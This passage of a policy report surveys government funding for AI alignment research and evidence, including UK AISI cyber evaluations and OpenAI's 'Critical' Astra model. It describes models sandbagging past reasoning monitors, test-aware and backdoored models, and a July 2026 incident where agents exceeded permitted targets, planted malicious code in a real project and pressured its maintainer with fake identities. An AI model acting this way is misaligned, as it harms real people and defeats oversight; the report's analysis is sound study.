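| Simulated physics data (Kahn) | Use data with known properties to study how models learn | Basic theory | Brooks |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment (Van Roy) | Model how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system | Basic theory | Stanford MS&E |
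| (Mis)aligned Preferences (Duchi, Johari, Van Roy) | Work out what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences | Basic theory | Stanford MS&E |

Five of the ten projects aim to make models safer, three work on basic theory, and two measure behaviour. None focuses mainly on verification or measuring capability.

Two of these decisions were close. Bei Jiang's project could count as verification, because it tackles failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find one. Jiang plans to use statistical tools that other fields developed for rare events, such as concentrating tests where failure is most likely. Suppose the coding model would plant a weakness only when a deadline conflicts with a security check, and that this conflict arises in 1% of its tasks. A thousand clean runs on those tasks alone would put the sabotage rate among them below 0.3% with 95% confidence, and the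 rate across all tasks below 0.003%. At 10,000 changes a year, that allows up to about one planted weakness every three years, whereas 1,000 clean runs on ordinary tasks would allow up to 30 a year.

The gain depends on knowing in advance where the failures occur and on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. The project belongs under measuring behaviour because it promises estimates, and a regulator would have to confirm that both assumptions hold before using those estimates to verify a claim. It is still the only one of the ten projects whose description mentions setting safety standards, which Brooks writes is impossible without a way to quantify such failures.

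The other project that was hard to classify is Zhijing Jin's, which promises "provable guarantees" for groups of AI agents. It is listed under making models safer because the guarantees are meant to reduce misaligned behaviour and help developers and policymakers keep control. Counting both projects as verification would bring that category to two projects out of ten.

Linglong Kong's project aims to establish whether retraining can be trusted to correct a model that misbehaves, or whether more fundamental safeguards are needed. A regulator might well ask the same question, because a company whose model misbehaves after release will probably offer to retrain it. A finding that retraining can't be trusted would be as useful as a finding that it can, because it would give the regulator grounds to reject the company's offer.

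These projects are not a representative sample of the fund. The institute picked three as illustrations, four came through a single Canadian funder, and the rest came from institutions that chose to publicise their awards. Brooks does not say whether the Canadian four are among the institute's 60. Even in a random sample of ten of the 60, finding no projects on capability would be compatible with about 14 in the full list. However, finding none is consistent with the call, which asked for mitigations. The institute also has its own staff to test what models can do, so it had less reason to pay outsiders to do this.

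### Three projects against the five conditions

The institute's three examples show that promising research can be far from evidence a regulator could use. The five conditions for such evidence are a claim about the specific system being assessed, a known error rate, results that outsiders can reproduce, results that hold up even if the system can detect that it is being tested, and a threshold for passing.

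LawZero is designing a system called Scientist AI. One part tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the system can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to copy bad habits from human writing. For reasoning, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden agenda.

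Testers could estimate the checker's error rate on a given kind of question by asking it questions with known answers and counting how often it accepted a false hypothesis. Outsiders could repeat the test if LawZero gave them access. Robustness is harder to establish. A checker with no goals of its own would have no reason to behave differently in a test, but a regulator would first have to show that it had none, which is itself a claim about alignment. Readable reasoning would help only if it reflected how the system reached its answer. A good result would be evidence about LawZero's design, so it would not support a claim about another company's coding model unless that company used the checker to monitor it.

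Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that produce a desired outcome. A standard example is the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, and the seller learns what they would really pay without having to trust them. The team wants to find suitable rules for AI systems, and is also studying "memory design", since developers can build a system to forget. For example, wiping the coding model's memory after each task might stop it from spreading one act of sabotage over many innocent-looking changes.

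This approach is promising for robustness, because mechanism designers assume from the start that people will conceal what they know when doing so benefits them. A rule that works under this assumption does not require the model to be honest in tests. Outsiders can also check a proof without access to any model. But the proof would describe an idealised agent that pursues consistent preferences, and a real model might act on a mix of inconsistent learned habits and ignore the incentive. A regulator would need separate evidence that the coding model resembled the agent in the theory, and an error rate for that evidence. The team also plans to study the balance between capability and safety, which might help a regulator see how much capability a strict threshold would sacrifice, but would not determine where to set the threshold.

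Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, are trying to make model training more predictable. During training, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the model's weights in small steps. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale, and will test whether researchers can use that predictability to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

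Knowing the distribution could eventually let researchers calculate an error rate, for example that 99% of training runs with this optimiser produce an aligned model. This evidence would come from the mathematics of training, so it would hold even if the finished model could recognise a test. But the distribution describes weights, and to get the 99% figure researchers would need to know which weights produce aligned behaviour, which is the original problem. A regulator deciding on one particular model would also have no way of telling whether it was among the 99% or the 1%. To reproduce the result on a leading model, outsiders would have to repeat very expensive training runs. The result would also cover only models trained with this optimiser, which companies have no duty to use.

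The ELLIS Institute's project on test awareness comes closer to meeting the five conditions than any of these three. The grant supports five full-time researchers for two years. They will publish open-source benchmarks, methods for probing models and code for steering them, so outsiders could repeat much of the work on models they can access. The team will also publish recipes for training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. Testers could use these recipes to train 100 models that behave well only when they detect a test, then measure a new method's error rate by counting how many it catches. However, models that learn to recognise tests without being taught to may differ from these, so a method that catches all 100 could still miss one that did.

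## What other public funders have commissioned

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, is paying researchers to make mathematical proofs about software practical. Such a proof holds whatever the AI that wrote the software was trying to do, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about models that can tell when they are being tested. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, more than twice what the Alignment Project raised.

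### ARIA's quantitative guarantees

The guarantee ARIA seeks combines a world model, a specification and a proof certificate. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's surroundings behave. The specification sets out what must or must not happen, for example that the chance of some harm must stay below a limit. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the certificate as an argument, which a computer can check efficiently, that a controller acting in that world model meets the specification.

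Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a reservoir, which overflows if the water rises 10 cm above its normal level. In the world model, the controller makes the water fall by 1 cm each minute with probability 2/3 and rise by 1 cm with probability 1/3, until the reservoir overflows or runs dry. The specification requires the chance of an overflow to be below 0.1%.

As its certificate, the AI system offers a score of 2^(*h* − 10), where *h* is the height of the water above normal in centimetres. The score doubles when the water rises by 1 cm and halves when it falls by 1 cm, so its average value a minute later is

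(1/3 × 2 × score) + (2/3 × 1/2 × score) = score.

The score starts at 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and equals 1 at the point of overflow. Because the score is never negative and does not rise on average, the chance of an overflow is at most 1/1,024, or just under 0.1%, as the specification requires. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and one of ARIA's teams, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, studies certificates based on supermartingales.

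Finding a suitable score for a power grid could be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. ARIA wants AI systems to search for the score and a small, trusted program to check it, so that nobody has to trust the AI to be right.

The reservoir also shows that a system can fail even when its proof is valid. Under this controller, the water falls by a third of a centimetre a minute on average. If the reservoir is normally 990 cm deep, it will probably run dry in about two days, and the certificate will still be valid because the specification covered only overflow. The world model can also be wrong. If heavy rain makes the water as likely to rise as to fall, the reservoir has a 99% chance of overflowing before it runs dry.

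In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis she revised in May 2026, Nora Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems produce more proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully. She also points out that anyone who relies on someone else's proof needs good reason to believe that it describes the system in question.

If those problems were solved, a certificate would be unusually good evidence for a regulator. It would concern a particular system, outsiders could recheck it, and the specification would contain the threshold. The system could not pass just by behaving well during a test, because the proof would cover every situation in the world model. The regulator would still have to measure how often the world model was wrong in the real world.

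The method can also apply to code. The company with the coding model might accept a change only if it came with a proof that no customer could read another customer's records. No model, aligned or not, could supply that proof for code that allowed this, but a misaligned model could still plant a weakness that the specification did not rule out. So Safeguarded AI mainly funds evidence about what AI systems produce. That evidence could make a model's alignment matter less in some uses, but it would not show that the model was aligned.

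The approach has a precedent in HACMS, an American defence research programme that built software with formal proofs of security. Ammann writes that the programme's components held up under sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. Such proofs have become much harder to produce as systems get larger, and ARIA is betting that AI can do much of the work.

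Most of the teams working on the theory come from mathematics and computer science departments, at universities from York to Pisa. Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford is working on the formal certification of AI agents, one of the projects closest to alignment. ARIA also sought social scientists to study how a specification should reflect the risks that different people are willing to accept. In one of the applied projects, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

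### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA originally hoped to change how companies deploy AI. Its early 2024 thesis proposed that powerful AI should reach users only through a verifiable "gatekeeper", and suggested that working examples would help build a consensus for this. If the plan had succeeded, it would have created demand for verification as well as supply.

The first version of the programme covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA planned to give a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to one organisation for the machine learning, and required that organisation to show strong governance. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for this grant shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five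 leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities he had been about to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus. It said that progress in AI had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to use powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, but this is less persuasive once such services are already on sale.

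Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA had planned for a future in which governments and companies insisted on verification. It kept funding proofs after that future seemed more remote, and now justifies them as a way to make society more resilient. A researcher could reasonably infer that ARIA wants better proofs, but not that it expects anyone to require them soon.

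ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The average grant of £2.75 million is about six times the Alignment Project's. In September 2026 ARIA opened another call, for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams must state which threats their proofs cover and what those proofs assume, and a separate group will try to break the results. ARIA will also help the teams get their software into use.

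These terms specify the evidence more precisely than the Alignment Project's did, though the grants are still push funding. The programme may also make AI systems more capable. Dalrymple expected AI companies to use ARIA's open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning. He thought this would benefit both sides, because those models would then be better at using the tools.

### The American plan and what Congress funded

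In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended a research programme on interpretability (what happens inside a model), control, and robustness (a model's ability to withstand attempts to make it misbehave). DARPA, the defence research agency, would lead the programme, working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and the National Science Foundation. The plan also proposed hackathons in which academics would look for faults in AI systems.

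This is close to what the Alignment Project wanted from its applicants. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that the plan's recommendations do not legally bind the agencies. The agencies also needed money from Congress.

Published figures for the budget of US CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), differ widely. The bill for fiscal year 2026, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives NIST about $1.25 billion for research and services but doesn't specify an amount for US CAISI. The bill refers agencies to a separate explanatory statement for how to allocate the money. The passages of that statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* set aside at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research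 and measurement, and up to $10 million for work through US CAISI.

The $55 million is therefore for all of NIST's AI work. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), a blog post from a company that helps people apply for grants, first describes the full amount as US CAISI's allocation, then divides it into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations made the distinction correctly in their April letter asking Congress for more funding.

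The Institute for Progress puts the centre's funding at about $15 million because it counts part of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which supports technology projects in federal agencies. The loan covers fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so half of it would add $5 million to the $10 million from Congress. Both figures are right, since Congress directed up to $10 million to the centre for the year and the centre had roughly $15 million to spend. NIST's budget office gives the centre's current funding as $11.0 million, perhaps because some money came from elsewhere in NIST.

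It is clearer who will use the work funded by this loan than it is for most of this funding. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, NIST's task is to develop ways to manage risk and evaluate models so that federal agencies can adopt AI securely. A government that tests products before using them is likely to pay for evidence about them, so the loan is a modest sign of demand, though mostly for evidence about security and capability. The fund's description emphasises "dual-use capabilities", meaning abilities that people can use for harm as well as good.

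In the two passages that Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress refers to research, measurement, standards and testing, but not to interpretability or control. The Institute for Progress estimates that even with $26 million a year, US CAISI could not afford to work with DARPA or help run the hackathons. DARPA and the National Science Foundation may have funded interpretability and control research from their own budgets, though it is unclear whether they did so in response to the plan. US CAISI's low funding therefore does not prove that the recommendation had no effect.

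### What a larger US CAISI would buy

For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for a much larger budget for US CAISI. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the request at $28.0 million, while the Institute for Progress puts it at $27 million, probably because it leaves out rising costs. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would raise AI spending by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, with $16.1 million for new work and $0.9 million for rising costs. Adding only the new work to the centre's existing $11.0 million gives about $27 million, and adding both gives $28 million.

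On the higher count, US CAISI would receive the whole increase and the rest of NIST's AI work would stay at $45 million. The administration also proposed cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, although about two-thirds of that cut would come from ending one-off projects that Congress had chosen. The request for US CAISI shows that the administration values the centre's work, but Congress was still considering the request in June 2026.

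According to Gates and Szakal, the centre would use the money to test commercial systems (including for cyber, chemical and biological threats), study leading Chinese models and their vulnerabilities, and assess how fast AI is advancing. It would also promote the adoption of American AI abroad. Most of this work is capability evaluation.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan assigns it. That is close to UK AISI's average budget of £60 million, or about $80 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. The similarity doesn't independently confirm the estimate, because the institute checked it against staffing at bodies such as UK AISI and was also one of the organisations that asked Congress for more money.

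Even with $84 million, US CAISI would be mainly a testing body. The think tank assigns $52 million to four areas of work before adding support staff, computing and other costs. About three-quarters of the $52 million would pay for developing evaluations and standards, running the evaluations and monitoring the field. Only $3.5 million would go to bringing AI expertise into government, which includes collaboration on interpretability, control and robustness. Some evaluations would look for backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves, and the think tank calls detecting them an open research problem.

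NIST has also funded two new AI centres through MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Both AI centres focus on manufacturing and on defending critical infrastructure, so they add little to the evidence on alignment.

### Canada, Australia, the European Union and Asia

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR runs a research programme for the institute. The programme's four projects, including Bei Jiang's on rare failures, are closer to alignment than most of US CAISI's planned work. The institute does more than fund outside research, so C$50 million is an upper limit on its alignment spending. Australia's AI Safety Institute also backs the Alignment Project, but its own spending on alignment research is unclear.

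Unlike these bodies, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator, with powers over the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control is the closest of these to alignment. Because the AI Office would itself use the evaluations it is paying for, these contracts are stronger evidence of regulatory demand than a research grant, though buying a test does not settle what score a developer must achieve.

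Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have government AI safety institutes. They test AI systems, but it is unclear whether they also pay outside researchers to work on alignment.

All these governments belong, with the UK and the US, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The new name is only weak evidence of the members' priorities, since they could measure alignment under it, but the change fits the pattern in the American budget.

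| Funder | Amount | Years | Main kind of evidence | Named regulatory user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Proofs about software and control systems | None |
| US CAISI | About $15 million, including part of a loan | Fiscal year 2026 | Capability evaluations and standards | None; federal agencies are intended users |
| Other AI work at NIST | About $45 million | Fiscal year 2026 | Measurement research | None |
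| DARPA and National Science Foundation, under the Action Plan | Unclear | Unclear | Interpretability, control and robustness research, if funded | Unclear |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million for the whole institute; alignment share unclear | Five years from 2024 | Estimates of rare failures, safer training and basic theory, judging by four projects | Unclear |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
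| EU AI Office | About €9 million offered | Tender in 2025 | Risk models and evaluations | The AI Office itself |
| Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Unclear for alignment | Unclear | Testing; alignment research unclear | Unclear |

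## Measurements of what models can do

Most of US CAISI's planned budget would pay for capability evaluations, so public money for AI safety may generally pay for measuring what models can do. UK AISI is the better test case because it has several times CAISI's budget and a broader remit.

UK AISI published 74 blog posts between the start of 2025 and 26 October 2026. The table counts each post once, under the main subject of its title and summary. Control research counts as an alignment method because the Alignment Project funds it too.

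| Category | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What models can do | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Behaviour | What models did, or tend to do, when they had a choice | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Safeguards | Protection against people who misuse or tamper with models | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Alignment methods | Ways to align, oversee, control or audit models | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Evaluation tools | Software, statistics and procedures for testing | 6 | 5 | 11 |
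| Other | Partnerships, grants, plans and studies of how people use AI | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | | 33 | 41 | 74 |

Capability is the largest research category, but it has only 16 of the 51 posts outside "other". Behaviour and alignment methods together also have 16. About five posts could reasonably fit another category, such as one on how models can assist fraud and one on how much they raise workers' productivity. Depending on where those posts go, the capability count would be between 13 and 18.

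The suspicion fits 2026 better than 2025. Capability posts rose from four to 12, and seven of those 12 were about cyberattacks, while posts on alignment methods fell from five to two. But the institute also published more on behaviour, with posts rising from one to eight. Tests of capability and behaviour together made up 5 of the 22 research posts in 2025 and 20 of the 29 in 2026.

Publication counts are a poor guide to spending. The count includes the £27 million Alignment Project as a single post, under "other", and a post about a new model's scores may take far less work than one about a new method. The blog also leaves out some of the institute's output, since research papers, such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues (2025), have their own section of the website and some work is never made public. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends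 Report* (December 2025) says that the institute had previously shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies. The count may therefore understate how much capability testing the institute does.

### A simulated attack on a corporate network

Several of the cyber posts report results from the same evaluation, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, with weaknesses an attacker can exploit one after another, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers give the model access to the network, as if an intruder had already got inside, and tell it to attack. To finish, the model must complete 32 steps and take over the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

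The model then works on its own until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Software records which steps it has completed, so the score does not depend on anyone's judgement. The model is told whether it has finished but gets no hints about partial progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Testers repeat the exercise, usually ten times for a leading model, and report the average number of steps completed and the number of full takeovers.

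No model had finished before April 2026, when UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had finished in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished six times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times. UK AISI had first reported two finishes for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

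In July, UK AISI and US CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network. It completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed it well below the leading models.

| Model | Month reported (2026) | Complete takeovers | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
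|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The intervals assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If a model's true success rate were 7%, it would succeed in three or more of ten attempts less than 3% of the time. If the rate were 65%, it would succeed in three or fewer less than 3% of the time. Three successes in ten attempts are therefore consistent with almost any rate between 7% and 65%, and hard to reconcile with a rate outside that range.

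Ten attempts each are too few to rank similar models. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, one or the other would still get at least six of the nine about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed to complete, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

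A single success shows that a model can take over this network, but failures are much less informative. If a model failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, by the calculation section one used for sabotage by the coding model. Even a 3% success rate would give an attacker who tried 100 times a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rate that high, testers would need about 100 failures in a row. UK AISI estimates that one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 100 would cost about $8,500, which a government can afford.

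A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens, which more attempts would not fix. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million token limit. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budget, scores on tests of mathematics, expert knowledge and computer tasks also kept rising well past the point where testers normally stop. Newer models generally made better use of the larger budgets, so a fixed limit may understate capability more with each generation.

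UK AISI accepts this problem in a set of shorter cyber tasks, where it limits every model to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old models with new ones. Even under that limit, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, so the institute can no longer use those tasks to measure how much better the next model is.

The network is also easier to attack than a well-run company's. It has no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, which might end a real attack. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the test does not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The institute plans to add active defences to future versions of the test.

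### How a low score becomes a claim of safety

Developers have mostly used capability evaluations to argue that their models are safe. This inability argument holds that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) attributes the term to Clymer and colleagues (2024). UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* acknowledges that the institute implicitly makes this argument whenever it uses a capability evaluation to show that a system is safe.

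Researchers from the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote the argument out in full for cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, presented it as part of a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. With invented scores, their method works like this:

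1. The developer describes a threat. For example, a person with technical skills but no security training might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in a power company's systems. The developer starts with the easiest threats, on the assumption that a model that cannot help with those cannot help with harder ones.
2. The developer chooses tasks to stand in for the threat, since nobody can test the model on a real power company. These are usually security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text.
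3. The developer sets a threshold by measuring people. Suppose untrained people solve 10% of the puzzles with only an internet search to help them, and junior security workers solve 40%. The threshold is then 40%.
4. Testers measure how well untrained people do with the model's help, or how well the model does alone, after trying hard to draw out its full ability. Suppose the best result is 25%.
5. Because 25% is below 40%, the developer concludes that the model does not make an untrained person as effective as a junior security worker, and so does not create an unacceptable risk of this attack.

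The developer repeats this for other threats and combines the results into a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test in advance for unfamiliar kinds of attack, so the template relies on watching for them after release and being ready to withdraw the model.

The score in step 4 is the firmest part of the argument, and the rest depends on judgement. Goemans and colleagues list ways each step could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of threats may be incomplete. A hostile state might also train the model on private data and get more out of it than the testers could. Tests are often flawed even when nobody has a reason to skew them. UK AISI contributed to a review of 445 language model benchmarks,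 which found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are meant to.

These doubts compound, so if each of the five steps had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the whole argument would have only a 77% chance. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that later work could assign probabilities to the claims. They also stated the threshold for overall risk in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably assess a numerical one.

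The inability argument is useful because it applies regardless of who is using the model or what goals it was trained to pursue. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can often retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and could retrain an aligned one to misbehave, so evidence of good behaviour at release soon loses its value. Evidence of inability stays useful for longer, though users might also add abilities that the original testers did not find.

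Now suppose the next model scores 45% in step 4. The developer can no longer reach the conclusion in step 5, which required a score below the threshold. The model could still be safe if safeguards stop criminals from using it and it never attacks anyone unprompted. The developer needs separate evidence for each of those claims, the second of which is about alignment.

A score just under the threshold should cause concern, because if the threshold is 40%, a slightly better prompt or a larger token budget could push a model that scored 39% over it. UK AISI therefore wrote in 2024 that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, and that more capable systems would need other arguments as well.

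### GPT-6 Astra passes the threshold

OpenAI reached this point in cyber in September 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

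On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level. That was enough to undermine the inability argument, which requires positive evidence that a model falls short of that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model.

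Deciding whether a model has met a threshold can require considerable judgement, as OpenAI's decision on Astra shows. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. It built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In assessments by experts, Astra also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI decided from all of this evidence together that Astra had met the threshold.

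OpenAI then had to defend the release on other grounds. It cited limits on access, monitoring and better refusals as protections against criminals. In its tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would be alarming if refusals were the only protection. To address the risk that Astra itself would do something unauthorised, the company cited behavioural evaluations and a monitoring system that can stop the model. It wrote that such monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models".

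Alignment evidence had thus become part of the case for releasing a commercial product. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had first released a model that it treated as "High", a lower cyber level than Astra's. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. But it also wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days after announcing that the model had crossed the threshold.

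Astra also makes future inability arguments harder to trust. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models at the time could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade detection, it could sandbag without being caught by the systems that monitor its reasoning. Astra was instructed to do this, so the result is not evidence that it has ever hidden an ability without being told to. But if a model like Astra got a low score on a test of, for example, chemical weapons skills, the company would need to show that the model had not sandbagged. Goemans and colleagues suggest training the model further on the tested tasks, which might reveal a hidden ability, but they warn that this can fail.

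### What a regulator could do with the results

The best argument for capability evaluations is that developers need them to know when other evidence of safety is required. Without them, OpenAI would have had less reason to delay Astra, and nobody outside the company would have known that the old argument for safety no longer held. If a government funded only alignment research, it might eventually learn how to check a model's intentions but not know which models most needed checking.

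Ministers can also use the evaluations to plan. UK AISI says that it tracks the pace of progress to inform how governments prepare, and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models tested by July 2026 were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. AISI's recruitment notice *Expression of Interest- Red Team* advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. This is some evidence that AISI's results reach ministers, but not that ministers act on them.

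The tests are also partly reproducible, which is a strength: two governments have used the same simulated network, and software does the scoring. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that they tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. An outsider with an ordinary subscription could not repeat that test.

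A completed attack meets the other conditions for usable evidence much better than a failed one. Both concern a specific system, although the regulator would have to retest each new checkpoint. Because a model cannot fake an ability, the main uncertainty after a completed attack is how well the result carries over to defended networks, and nobody has measured how often it fails to. A completed attack could therefore justify restricting access or demanding further evidence. When a model fails, the regulator has to consider whether it had too few tokens or attempts, or deliberately underperformed, so a failure is weak grounds for approving it.

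UK AISI reports how many steps a model completes but not how many should prevent its release, and Goemans and colleagues leave others to decide what level of risk is acceptable. A regulator that adopted OpenAI's threshold would still have to decide how many well-protected systems count as "many", and how much evidence of alignment a developer must produce once its model can attack that many.

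## Tests of how models behave

Once a model can do serious damage, its developer needs evidence that it won't. UK AISI got its most striking evidence on whether models will do such damage by accident, when a capability evaluation went wrong in July 2026.

### Attacks on real people in July 2026

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, in which the institute ran seven models on the two networks 122 times in total. The institute gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block attacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to reach a target by corrupting software the target uses. It proposed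 malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

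The 21% figure should not be read as the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers, because the institute did not design the test to measure behaviour and its own set-up contributed to the result. In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the permitted targets. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but, as OpenAI points out, it did not explain how they could use the internet. But Mythos 5 sometimes went beyond the permitted targets even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

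The nine runs also influenced one another, so they are not independent evidence. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The incident showed that a leading model would deceive real people to finish a task, without anyone telling it to. A week earlier, UK AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations but had never seen a model try to manipulate real people.

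### Replaying the incident

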